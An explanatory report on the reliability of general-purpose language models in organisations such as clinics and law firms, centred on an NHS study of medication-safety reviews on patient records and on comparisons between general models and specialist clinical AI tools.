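# How reliable general-purpose AI models are in hospitals, law firms and other high-stakes organisations

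## What it means for a general model to be reliable in an organisation

General-purpose AI models are large language models that developers train for many tasks rather than for a particular profession or organisation. The best known are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Doctors, lawyers and consultants ask them work questions both directly and through specialist tools, which are products for one profession that usually connect a general-purpose model to a professional database. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* summarises a comparison that included two such tools for medicine, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI.

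A model is trained before anyone uses it at work, on text that does not include the hospital's current drug list, the law firm's client files or yesterday's blood test. Such facts make up the organisational context, which is everything true of a particular organisation that affects the right answer, including its patients, rules and unwritten habits. *From Data Stewardship to Model Stewardship* (2026), a paper on the governance of health data, points out that even patient records reflect the workflows, billing incentives and resource limits of the institution that kept them. A model trained on records from a university hospital with an aggressive sepsis protocol therefore learns different patterns from one trained on a community hospital's records, even if both sets of records are accurate.

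The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software fetches documents or records relevant to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* tested GPT-4 on five hepatitis B cases, written for the study, for which the World Health Organization's 2015 and 2024 guidelines recommend different treatment. The test took place a few days after the new guideline came out. GPT-4 agreed with the new guideline 51% of the time when it answered from its training alone and 91% of the time when it had the document. GPT-4 is long out of date, but later models also can't have learned guidelines that appeared after their training.

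A general model can give bad advice when it lacks local facts. A doctor in Vienna asks how to estimate an osteoporosis patient's risk of fracture, and the model recommends a bone density scan together with FRAX, a calculator that uses about ten variables. This follows the American guideline, but *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) explains that the guideline for German-speaking countries uses a different tool with about fifty additional variables. In a legal example from *EdgeJury* (2026), a paper on combining small models, one model told a user that people may record a conversation they take part in without the other party's consent. That is true in many American states, but California, Florida and Illinois require everyone's consent, so an employee in Los Angeles who relied on the answer could break the law. Both answers are based on real rules,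 and nothing in their wording would warn the reader that different rules apply locally.

### Reliability as a probability

Long before there were language models, the American National Standards Institute defined software reliability as the probability that a program runs without failure for a given time in a given environment. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adapts this definition to language models by replacing time with a number of future tasks. Zhao, who co-wrote that paper, develops the consequences in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026).

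The important words in the old definition are "given environment". Suppose a program has a bug in one function. A user who calls the function daily has an unreliable program, while a user who never calls it may not have seen a failure in years, and the two are running identical code. Engineers describe the difference with an operational profile, which lists the tasks a system meets in use and how often each occurs. Zhao combines the profile with a record of failures in one sum:

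probability of failure = Σ P(x) × F(x)

Here x runs over all the tasks, P(x) is task x's share of the organisation's use of the system, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on that task and 0 otherwise. Deciding whether an answer is a failure requires a procedure, which engineers call the oracle. In a clinic, it might be a panel of doctors.

Zhao gives the formula for a simplified case in which the software never changes, every task starts afresh and the oracle makes no mistakes. But a language model can answer the same question differently on different days, or when someone rewords it. We can still use the same sum if we group tasks into kinds and let F be the share of occasions, from 0 to 1, on which the system fails at tasks of each kind.

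In this formula, the organisation's work determines P, and F depends on both the model's answers and what the organisation counts as a failure. This is why Zhao calls reliability user-specific and argues that nobody can state it for a model in general.

Some researchers define reliability differently. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide it into consistency, robustness, predictability and the severity of failures, and treat all four as independent of raw ability. Across 15 models, they found that large gains in ability had brought only small gains in this kind of reliability. These properties are useful, but a system can be consistent while giving the same wrong answer every time.

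### Why a benchmark score is a different number

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a marking scheme. Its score is an average over those questions, which amounts to using the formula with the benchmark's mix of tasks and definition of failure. The score doesn't measure how reliable the model would be in an organisation with a different mix of tasks or a different definition of failure.

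A model's average score can understate or overstate how reliable it will be in a particular organisation. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested three models on the European Union's data-protection law and on Saudi Arabia's. Accuracy was 0.60 to 0.71 across both laws combined, 0.89 to 0.93 on the European law, and 0.29 to 0.46 on the Saudi law. The combined score would lead a firm in Brussels to underestimate the models and a firm in Riyadh to overestimate them badly. When asked directly for a Saudi citation, the models mostly gave specific but wrong article numbers.

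Zhao traces part of the problem to differences in what tests are for. Debug testing is meant to find faults, so it favours hard and suspicious cases. Acceptance testing estimates how often the system will fail in ordinary use, so it needs ordinary cases in their ordinary proportions. Many benchmarks are closer to debug testing, because easy questions do not separate one model from another. Zhao illustrates the difference with E. N. Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent one failure every fifty years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

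A model's accuracy also depends on the form of the questions. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed multiple-choice medical questions so that the correct option became "none of the other answers". Accuracy fell sharply across leading systems, in some cases by more than a third, although the medical content was the same. Patients do not give doctors a list of possible answers, and other studies in the same account found lower scores when models had to ask follow-up questions or work with incomplete information.

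If a benchmark reports results for each kind of task, an organisation can reweight them to match its own mix of tasks. But reweighting cannot account for kinds of task that the benchmark left out, and public tests are unlikely to include questions whose answers depend on one hospital's drug list.

### Two clinics with the same model

Suppose a model fails on 1% of routine cases and 10% of complicated ones. At a walk-in clinic where 90% of cases are routine, its overall failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%. At a referral clinic where half the cases are routine, the rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10%, or 5.5%. The same model fails nearly three times as often at the referral clinic because more of the cases there are complicated. Even at the walk-in clinic, complicated cases account for more than half the failures, though they make up only 10% of cases.

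The gap widens over a series of cases. If failures are independent, the walk-in clinic has a 68% chance of handling twenty cases without a failure, and the referral clinic has a 32% chance.

Models differ in how much the mix of questions affects their average accuracy. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested GPT-4o on two sets of reading questions, and it scored 90.9% on one and 55.2% on the other. It would average about 87% if nine in ten questions came from the easier set, but about 59% if only one in ten did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84% on the same sets, so it would average about 89% and 85% on those mixes. The mixes were hypothetical and both models are now old, but the comparison shows that a model with even performance is a safer choice for an organisation that cannot predict its workload.

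So far, a failure has meant a medical mistake. Suppose both clinics adopt a stricter rule, under which an answer also fails if it names a drug the clinic cannot dispense or skips a referral step the clinic requires. If another 3% of routine answers and 5% of complicated ones fail under this rule, though all are medically sound, the failure rate rises to 4% for routine cases and 15% for complicated ones.

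| | Medical mistakes only | Local rules included |
|---|---|---|
| Walk-in clinic (90% routine, 10% complicated) | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Referral clinic (50% routine, 50% complicated) | 5.5% | 9.5% |

The walk-in clinic's failure rate has more than doubled, although neither the model nor the patients changed. It is now close to the referral clinic's old rate, so the two clinics could publish nearly equal failure rates that mean quite different things.

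*GP or ChatGPT?*, a study of antibiotic prescribing, shows the same effect in real answers. It gave 24 written cases to six models from the time of Llama 3.1 and compared their answers with the national guidelines of Ireland, the United Kingdom, the United States and Norway, which countries adapt to local data on resistant bacteria. The models chose the right antibiotic in 59% to 100% of cases. Their references to guidelines were much less accurate, with only 0% to 13% correct for Norway. A Norwegian practice might be fairly content with these models if it cared only about the drug, but it would have to fail almost every answer if it required a correct reference to the national guideline.

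Any measured failure rate is an estimate from a limited number of cases. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a company will accept a customer-support model only if it can be 95% confident that serious failures affect fewer than 2.5% of conversations. Tests suggest a rate of 1.8%, but the upper confidence bound is 2.9%, so the evidence does not support acceptance. Clinics would soon face the same problem. Four failures in 200 representative cases give an estimate of 2% and an upper bound of roughly 4.5%. Zhao presents the proposal as a research agenda and acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the whole method on a working service.

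### Context errors and factual errors

The extra failures under the clinics' stricter rule are context errors, which are answers that are plausible in general but wrong for the particular patient, client or place. To catch one, the checker needs the same local facts that the model lacked or ignored. Anyone with a good reference work can catch a factual error, such as an invented court case or a false account of what a drug contains, because it is wrong everywhere. In medication reviews on real NHS patient records, context errors were more common than factual errors.

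*Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts* (Michelle Li, Marinka Zitnik and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) defines contextual errors as outputs that "appear plausible but miss critical patient or situational information". Its preprint, *One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025), gives examples. In one, a patient comes to the emergency department with severe symptoms and has never followed up a referral to a cancer specialist. The obvious advice, to remind the patient to book the appointment, is medically unobjectionable but useless if the patient lives far from the clinic and has no childcare. Another example concerns isoniazid, a drug that prevents tuberculosis. The World Health Organization recommends it for people with HIV wherever tuberculosis is common, but doctors still debate when to start it, and the answer depends partly on local infection risk and health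 services.

Li and colleagues see two common causes of failure. A model may be used in a different hospital or population from the one it learned from, or its training may have consisted of textbooks and exam questions that leave out most of what complicates real care. They find the existing remedies hard to scale. Careful prompting depends on the user's skill and available time, and there may be very little time in an emergency department. Further training on local cases needs curated data and can make the model worse at other tasks. Retrieval works only where good documents exist, and they often don't exist for patients in poor regions.

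The paper proposes "context switching", in which a model adjusts its reasoning at the time of use, without retraining, to the specialty, the population and the data available. Such a model might classify a tumour from tissue images when it has them, and from laboratory values and clinical notes when it does not. The paper reports no experiment, so evidence on whether models can do this has to come from elsewhere.

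There is some encouraging evidence that a general model can adapt its answers to the user's location. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash inferred the patient's country from the language of the question and changed its emergency advice accordingly. When the researchers stated the location, the advice followed that instead. The study tested only one set of symptoms and had no doctors' answers for comparison, so it shows that the model responds to context but not that its advice was right. Naming the country could also help users outside the United States with legal and administrative questions. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, put 60 such topics to seven models without naming a country. When the instructions demanded a single answer, 74.5% of replies to English prompts assumed American rules.

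Even when a question states the relevant context, a model can answer for a different one. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, asked two recent models for the income limits of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and named the state in every question. On 25 of 153 items, GPT-5.6 Sol gave another state's current figure, and gave it again when Feng repeated the question. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 10. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a Maryland figure when asked about pregnancy coverage in Louisiana. Asking each question twice would not have exposed these errors. The models had no documents to consult and ran at minimal reasoning settings, so a system with retrieval might well do better.

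When documents are available, a model still has to weigh them against what it learned in training. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) notes that models sometimes stick to outdated knowledge despite a newer guideline, and sometimes defer to a flawed text.

Some of the context a model needs is not in any document. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*, Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026) recorded the questions that skin cancer patients asked while practising how to dress a wound. Of the 160 questions that needed a reply, 41.9% depended on something outside the written procedure, such as "Is this the tape?" They then put the questions to seven general-purpose models. Adding the full procedure and a clinical handout cut the average error rate from 68% to 55%, but the best model still erred on 39%. When given the procedure, six of the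 seven models more often moved on to a later step before the patient had finished the current one. A good answer to the tape question would have to state that the assistant cannot see the object and tell the patient how to recognise tape.

### Three views of where reliability comes from

One view is that a general model will be reliable in an organisation if it is capable enough. The best-known source of this view is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power keep beating AI researchers' attempts to encode human expertise by hand. *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can*, a 2025 essay by the management scholar Ethan Mollick in One Useful Thing, asks whether the same will hold for organisations. If it does, a company can define good output and let a model that has learned from results work out how to produce it,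 without first mapping its own tangled procedures. Supporters can also cite the comparison in CED Clinic's account, in which general-purpose models beat the specialist tools. They can accept that context matters, because they expect a strong model to notice what is missing and then ask for it, look it up or state what its answer assumes.

Others think that reliable answers need local knowledge, which general ability cannot replace. In a post reproduced in OncoDaily's *Marinka Zitnik*, Zitnik says that medical AI fails because it lacks context, not scale. If two clinics ask a question in the same words but the right answers differ, a model that sees only those words and gives both clinics the same answer must be wrong for at least one of them, however capable it is. Mollick's essay describes a similar problem within a company. Employees mapping their own company found whole processes whose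 output nobody used, and semi-official routes for getting things done. The chief executive put his head on the table when a manager walked him through the map. If the people in charge do not know how their organisation works, a model is unlikely to guess correctly. On this view, the effort should go into records, retrieval and local testing.

The remaining view, which has a long history in the study of organisational safety, is that reliability is a property of the institution. Patients and clients are exposed only to the errors that remain after the institution has chosen which questions to put to the model, kept its records current and checked the answers. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) treats the AI assistant as one layer in a supervised system, where it looks for discrepancies and reinforces fixed clinical rules without replacing them. Zhao also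 notes that response accuracy alone cannot establish the reliability of a workflow that includes human review. If doctors at the referral clinic catch four out of five failures, the rate reaching patients falls from 5.5% to 1.1%, which is lower than the 1.9% at a walk-in clinic that does not check the answers. If automation bias leads the doctors to accept answers that their own judgement should have led them to reject, the rate rises back towards 5.5%.

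## Medication reviews on NHS patient records

The failure rates of the two clinics above are hypothetical. Measured rates are scarce because researchers seldom get to test a model on actual patient records. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested a general-purpose model on the records of patients in north-west England. The researchers, who came from the British government and several universities, asked the model to find problems with the patients' medicines and had an experienced clinician mark every answer.

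In a medication review, a reviewer checks everything a patient takes. The reviewer looks for drugs that are unsafe together or with the patient's illnesses, doses that are too high, missing protective drugs and needed blood tests that nobody has ordered. The task is a good test of how well a model uses context, because the facts about the drugs are in any good reference book, but the right advice depends on who is taking them and why.

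### How the team ran the test

The records covered 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. They held coded entries for diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and hospital stays, often hundreds per patient, but not the free-text notes that doctors write during consultations. Software put each patient's entries in date order and passed them to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so the records could stay inside a secure research environment.

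The model had one attempt at reviewing each patient, without a drug reference, guidelines or any way to ask questions. It had to decide whether the patient needed an intervention, list the problems with evidence from the record, and propose what to do.

The team picked 300 patients. A hundred had records that broke one of ten prescribing safety rules, for example by showing a beta-blocker prescribed to someone with asthma. Another hundred were similar in age, sex, number of drugs and recent GP contact, but their records broke none of the rules. The team drew the last hundred at random from patients whose records also broke none, and the model had flagged half of that hundred in an earlier pass. After the team removed 23 patients with poor data, 277 remained. They were sicker and took more drugs than a typical GP's patients, so the study's headline scores would not apply to an ordinary practice.

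The team first checked whether the records could supply the right answers for judging the model. After a medication review, NHS staff can enter a code to show whether they recommended a change, but medicines changed within three months at almost the same rate after either kind of code (30.8% and 30.2%). A hospital that compares a model's advice with old records to find errors may have the same problem. The team instead relied on one clinician with expertise in medicines who had not helped build the system. The clinician saw the model's answer and the same coded record the model had been given, and assessed each problem and each proposed intervention.

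### From noticing a problem to solving it

The clinician found a problem that needed action in 206 of the 277 patients, and the model flagged all of them. It identified all the problems correctly in only 121. The intervention it proposed was also right for 71 of those 121, partly right for 46, and wrong for 4.

The other 71 patients needed no intervention. The model correctly recommended none for 59 of them and raised false alarms about the other 12. Together with the 71 interventions it got fully right (the matching number is a coincidence), those 59 make 130 fully correct reviews out of 277, or 46.9%.

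The model agreed with the clinician 95.7% of the time on whether a patient needed attention, but it got the whole review right for 34% of the 206 patients who needed something done. Nearly half of its 130 fully correct reviews were of patients for whom the correct advice was to do nothing.

Most of the shortfall came from 85 patients for whom the model's list of problems was partly right. For 57 of them the list mixed real problems with mistaken ones, and for the other 28 it was correct but incomplete. A reader can throw out a nonsensical review, but checking one with three sound points and two bad ones takes about as much expertise as writing it.

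Results were worse for complicated patients. The researchers combined the clinician's marks into a score from 0 to 1, which averaged 0.83 for patients on four or fewer medicines and 0.65 for those on fifteen or more. Age and number of illnesses had similar effects, but older patients tend to have more illnesses and take more medicines, so the researchers could not separate the three effects. Together, the three measures explained only about 10% of the variation in scores, so keeping the system away from a practice's oldest patients would not be enough to make it safe.

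Normand and colleagues also estimated that, among ordinary adults who broke none of the safety rules, the model would agree with the clinician on whether to act about 95.5% of the time. They don't estimate how often its reviews would be fully correct, which is the figure a GP would want. The same calculation implies that about 41.5% of these adults have a medication problem that needs action. Either the NHS has a very large number of unsafe prescriptions waiting to be corrected, or the study set a low bar for what counts as a problem.

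### Five kinds of failure

The team went through every faulty review and found 178 failures in 148 patients. They sorted them into five groups.

Overconfidence was the most common type of failure, with 51 cases. In one, a patient was taking methotrexate for a rheumatic disease and naproxen, a common painkiller that can interact dangerously with it. The model identified the interaction and recommended withholding the methotrexate. But only specialists prescribe methotrexate in such cases, and stopping it could bring a serious disease back, so the right response was to call the rheumatologist. The model acted too soon in this way in 42 of the 51 cases and missed a safety concern altogether in the other 9.

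In another 49 failures, the model applied a standard guideline to a patient it did not suit. One was an 80-year-old woman with heart disease, heart failure, kidney disease and documented frailty, who had come off aspirin, a statin, an ACE inhibitor and a beta-blocker nine months earlier. The model listed all four drugs as omissions and recommended restarting them. That might have been good advice for a less frail patient, but the clinician considered the withdrawal sensible end-of-life planning.

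In 30 cases the model misread how British health care works in practice. A 56-year-old woman had prescriptions for 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg tablets of ramipril, a blood pressure drug. The model called this a duplicate and recommended stopping the smaller tablet, but she needed both to make up her intended dose of 3.75 mg, which no single tablet contains. In another record, a woman with type 1 diabetes had no insulin prescription, and the model advised starting insulin urgently. People with type 1 diabetes cannot live without insulin, so she must have been getting it already. The clinician concluded that a hospital was supplying it, probably through a pump, and that the GP's prescription list didn't show it.

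Only 25 failures were factual errors. The oddest were about Monomil XL, a brand of the angina drug isosorbide mononitrate. In three reviews, the model described it as containing the blood thinner clopidogrel, as a calcium channel blocker and as an opioid. The model also misstated British treatment thresholds for 11 patients and sometimes treated an anti-inflammatory gel as having the same risks as a tablet.

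In the remaining 23 failures, which the paper classifies as "process blindness", the model's goal was sound but the steps it recommended were unsafe. For example, it recommended that a 27-year-old woman with severe obesity stop her contraceptive pill, which it assessed as less effective at her weight, and then discuss alternatives. This would have left her without contraception in the meantime.

A clinician then rated how much harm the failures would do if someone followed the advice without checking it. The paper reports no harm for 48.3%, mild harm for 43.5% and moderate harm for 7.5%, with one failure potentially severe and none likely to cause death. Those percentages fit 147 ratings (71, 64, 11 and 1) but not 178, so the ratings probably cover one failure for nearly every affected patient. If so, about 4% of all reviews could have caused moderate harm or worse.

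The potentially severe case was a 76-year-old woman with heart failure and an irregular heartbeat who took verapamil. Verapamil is dangerous in heart failure, and the model recommended stopping it at once. But the drug was probably controlling her heart rate, and she needed a replacement before stopping it. Normand and colleagues warn against being too reassured by the ratings, because adjusting long-term medicines gives a model fewer chances to do serious harm than emergency care does.

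### Repeated runs and other models

The team ran the model ten times on each patient with identical input. The clinician could not mark thousands of reviews, so a second language model compared each one with the clinician's verdict and scored it from 0 to 1. For a typical patient, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by about 0.55. Scores were steady for only 27 of the 190 patients. The scoring model was far more consistent, so nearly all of this variation came from the reviews.

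Even the model's yes-or-no answers varied between runs. If it had flagged a patient once, it did so again 96.4% of the time, but if it had passed a patient, it passed the same patient again only 62.9% of the time. A practice that ran the system twice could therefore get two different lists of flagged patients. Repeated runs can reveal this inconsistency, but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

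The same automatic scoring allowed a comparison of six configurations, covering four models.

| Model and setting | Mean score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, medium reasoning | 0.459 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning | 0.435 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning | 0.426 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning | 0.334 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.239 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.196 |

The smaller OpenAI model scored 27% below the larger one. The paper reports a 37.4% drop, but that is how far the larger model's score exceeds the smaller one's. MedGemma is a version of Google's Gemma with extra medical training, which helped a little, but both of OpenAI's general models scored much higher. The gaps between the three reasoning settings are not much bigger than the margin of error, so the paper's preference for medium reasoning has little support. The model found more of the real problems at the high setting than at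 the low one, but it also raised more false ones.

The answer key for this comparison came from the clinician's marks on gpt-oss-120b's own reviews. If another model noticed a genuine problem that neither gpt-oss-120b nor the clinician had listed, the scoring would count it as an error. The ranking may well be right, but this makes the size of the lead doubtful.

The team also added a line to each record stating that the patient was White, Asian or Black. The average scores were 0.472, 0.474 and 0.471 respectively, so ethnicity made almost no difference on this measure.

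### Testing the conclusion about context

Normand and colleagues counted 153 contextual failures and 25 factual ones, a ratio of about six to one. They conclude from this that the main obstacle is how models apply knowledge, and that bigger knowledge bases or better retrieval won't fix most of the failures.

That ratio depends a good deal on how the failures are sorted. Some of the 153 contextual failures would be bad advice for anyone, so they are not really context errors. Patients on methotrexate for arthritis normally need folic acid, and the paper counts the model's failure to mention it as overconfidence. The model also recommended stopping the antidepressant duloxetine overnight. The drug needs tapering, which is ordinary pharmacology, yet the paper counts this error as process blindness. Moving all 23 cases of process blindness and the 9 missed safety concerns to the factual side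 would surely be too generous, since many of the 23 did depend on the individual patient. Even then, there would be 121 contextual failures against 57 factual ones, or about two to one, so the conclusion would still hold in a weaker form.

The safety rules offer some independent support for the idea that the model knew the textbook rules but had trouble with the rest of the review. In 52 patients, the clinician confirmed that a rule had caught a real problem. The model named that problem in 43 of them and proposed a suitable remedy in 40 (77%). This was an easier test than a complete review, because the model only had to get one known problem right and could be wrong about the others. Still, 77% is well above the 34% for complete reviews.

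Missing data can't explain the model's errors, because the model and the clinician worked from the same coded record. In several cases, that record contained the information the model needed. A 95-year-old man appeared to be on two drugs of the same type, ramipril and quinapril, and the model warned of kidney damage. A note on the prescription explained that he was taking ramipril only until quinapril came back into stock. The model recommended that an 84-year-old woman stop simvastatin, but her record already contained an instruction to stop it while she took an antibiotic. A pregnant woman had moved from one dose of venlafaxine to another. The model added the two doses together, arrived at 525 mg a day and advised stopping both, although the record noted that she wasn't taking them at the same time.

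The prompt also explained that duplicate prescriptions are a common way to reach a dose that no single tablet provides. It told the model to consider whether a patient was near the end of life, and it listed preventive drugs for very frail patients among the things that need no intervention. The model still flagged the ramipril tablets as a problem and recommended the four heart drugs for the frail woman, so a lack of information is unlikely to explain such failures.

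Other cases required knowledge that British clinicians pick up at work and rarely write down. For example, a hospital may supply a diabetic's insulin without it appearing on the GP's prescription list. A longer record would help with this only if it happened to mention the patient's insulin pump. Sometimes neither the clinician nor the model had the decisive fact. The coded data didn't explain why the woman with heart failure was taking verapamil. The consultation notes might have, and with them the model would probably have made fewer mistakes of this sort. When the clinician could not know the answer either, the model would have done better to recommend finding out.

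The prompt made this error more likely. Normand and colleagues worried that the model would give bland advice to see a doctor, so their prompt required specific actions. It gave "Stop diltiazem" as an example of a good recommendation and "Review cardiac medications" as a bad one. Referring a patient to a specialist did not count unless the model also stated what needed to happen. The clinician then marked the model down for not consulting the rheumatologist. Premature action accounts for 42 failures, and in another 12, classified as process blindness, the model should also have gathered information first. Together these are 30% of all failures, and nobody knows how many would have been avoided if the prompt had allowed the model to ask. The team acknowledges the problem. They had less than a month between finalising the system's design and losing access to the data, so they could not try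 many alternatives.

But a more cautious prompt may not be enough. Bali and colleagues, whose test involved skin cancer patients practising how to dress a wound, repeated it with explicit instructions not to assume anything about the patient that the model could not observe, but to ask or describe what to look for. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, still erred on 47.5% of questions on average, and none averaged below 36%.

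### How far to trust the judge

The study depends on the opinion of one clinician, who saw the model's answer while forming it, and people in this position tend to drift towards the answer they are shown. Normand and colleagues used the repeated runs to estimate the size of this effect. Given how often the model contradicted itself, they expected a fresh run to match the clinician's verdicts on whether to act in about 87.8% of patients. The run the clinician saw matched in 95.7%. The gap of about eight percentage points is their minimum estimate of how far the clinician leaned towards the model.

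This makes the perfect detection score less impressive. The clinician found nothing wrong with any of the 59 patients the model had passed, yet when the model reviewed patients it had passed before, it flagged more than a third of them. Those later flags may all have been false alarms, or some may have been real problems that the clinician didn't look for, having just read that the patient was fine. Any tendency to agree with the model would mostly have raised its scores, so an independent judge might have put the share of fully correct reviews below 46.9%.

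Some of the clinician's verdicts are also open to dispute. The model recommended a statin for a woman with ischaemic heart disease, and the clinician marked this as a factual error because her QRISK score was 7.8%, under the 10% threshold for treatment. But QRISK estimates the risk that people without cardiovascular disease will develop it, and she already had it. In the case of the frail woman, the clinician's reading is much more plausible than the model's, but the clinician inferred it from the same codes that the model saw, and nobody asked the woman or her GP why she had stopped her four drugs. Experts often disagree about such judgements. When this clinician reviewed patients flagged by an established safety rule, the clinician thought the flag was a false alarm in 22 of 73 cases.

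Most importantly, the study had no human comparison. We don't know how often a GP or pharmacist, given only the same record and one attempt, would name every problem and propose the right remedy for each. They might do so less than half the time.

### Later tests

All the models in the NHS study were open-weight ones from 2025, and Normand and colleagues did not have the computing power to run the largest. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, tested the same four models along with newer commercial ones. They wrote 467 questions from published prescribing rules. Some simply asked the model to apply a rule to a patient. Others came in pairs that differed in one fact about the patient, such as age or kidney function, which changed whether the rule applied. Each question contained all the information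 the model needed, so the test measures how well models use context, separately from whether they have access to it.

| Model | Ordinary questions correct | Changed-fact questions correct | Both questions in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.7% | 33.3% | 5.6% |
| MedGemma 27B | 67.6% | 51.4% | 23.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.5% | 47.5% | 24.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 79.6% | 56.8% | 30.3% |
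| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 48.1% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.2% | 52.5% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 63.4% | 38.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.7% | 69.9% | 48.3% |

All 28 models in the test did worse on the changed-fact questions. Most had particular trouble withdrawing a warning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 62.0% correctly when the new fact made a drug unsafe, but only 35.3% when it made the drug safe. Often a model's explanation mentioned the change, but its final answer kept the old warning. This looks similar to the ramipril case, where the model gave a warning even though the prompt contained the explanation.

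These results support the NHS study's main claim with a cleaner method, because they were scored against fixed answers that other experts had checked, with no judge who could favour the model. They also show that the problem persisted in the next models. Gemini 3.1 Pro did by far the best and had no particular difficulty withdrawing warnings, but it got both halves of a pair right less than half the time. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-5. The strongest models of late 2026 were not tested and may have closed much of the gap. *RxEval* (2026), a benchmark of prescribing decisions for detailed patient cases, describes similar lapses by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which sometimes ignored a documented allergy or a drug the patient was already taking.

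Normand and colleagues suggest that an automatic lookup in a drug database could deal with factual errors like the one about Monomil XL. A hospital in Shanghai has since tried a similar approach. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) had a small open-weight model, Qwen3-14B, check 213 outpatient prescriptions. Working from its training alone, the model contradicted the drug's official leaflet or accepted clinical guidance in 19.7% of them. When software looked up each drug by its code and added the leaflet to the prompt, the figure fell to 4.7%. Retrieval works on errors of this kind, but they were only a small part of the problems in the NHS reviews.

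The Shanghai study also compared the model with pharmacists, which the NHS study did not. Two junior pharmacists, working without AI, caught 34 of the 62 faulty prescriptions, or 55%. When given the leaflets, the model caught all 62. The senior pharmacists who set the answer key had not seen the model's output, so it could not have swayed their answers. However, the task was much easier than a full medication review. Half the prescriptions had no more than two drugs, and every fault was a wrong dose, a duplicate or a drug that did not match the diagnosis.

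On its own, the model also flagged 15 sound prescriptions. When the junior pharmacists reviewed its alerts and made the final decision, they raised only 5 false alarms and missed one faulty prescription. Each review took them about half as long as without the model. In the NHS study, nobody could accept or reject the model's advice before the clinician graded it, so the 46.9% figure measures the model alone.

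## General models compared with specialist clinical tools

A hospital worried about failures like those on the NHS records can give its doctors a specialist clinical tool instead of a general-purpose model on its own. Several companies offer such tools and present them as safer than general chatbots. OpenEvidence is free to verified American clinicians and earns money from advertising, while UpToDate Expert AI belongs to a paid medical reference service. In June 2026, researchers at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, published results in *Nature Medicine* that favoured general models. By mid-July, two other teams had published results that favoured the specialist tools.

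### Three tests at NYU Langone

The study began as a preprint, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, in which Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared the two tools with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two tests. The journal version used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 instead and added a third test.

The first test consisted of 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a public collection in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The second used 500 items from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. The system being tested writes the next reply in each conversation, and a grader, usually another language model, awards points for meeting criteria that physicians set for that conversation.

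For the third test, the team took 100 queries that NYU clinicians had sent to the hospital's internal version of GPT during ordinary work. The team also included Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, as a baseline. Twelve American physicians took part in the grading, without knowing which system had written each answer. Three of them rated each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, and flagged any harmful or invented content.

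The exam and HealthBench scores below come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, and the physicians' ratings from the journal's *Peer Review File*.

| System | Exam questions correct | HealthBench (0 to 100) | Clinicians' queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77 | 3.52 |
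| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |

The general models did better than the specialist tools on all three tests, though sometimes narrowly. Claude answered only three more of the 500 exam questions correctly than OpenEvidence. The physicians' ratings are better evidence, because all twelve raters independently ranked the general models above the specialist tools. The raters agreed far less about individual answers, though 89% to 95% of their marks were within a point of each other.

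OpenEvidence's lowest rating was for clarity, at an average of 2.84. If the overall score is a simple average of the four ratings, it averaged about 3.37 on the other three, so confusing presentation accounts for a good part of its lower overall score. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher interviewed about the study in Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026), was not surprised that clinicians preferred the general models, which are more fluent and conversational.

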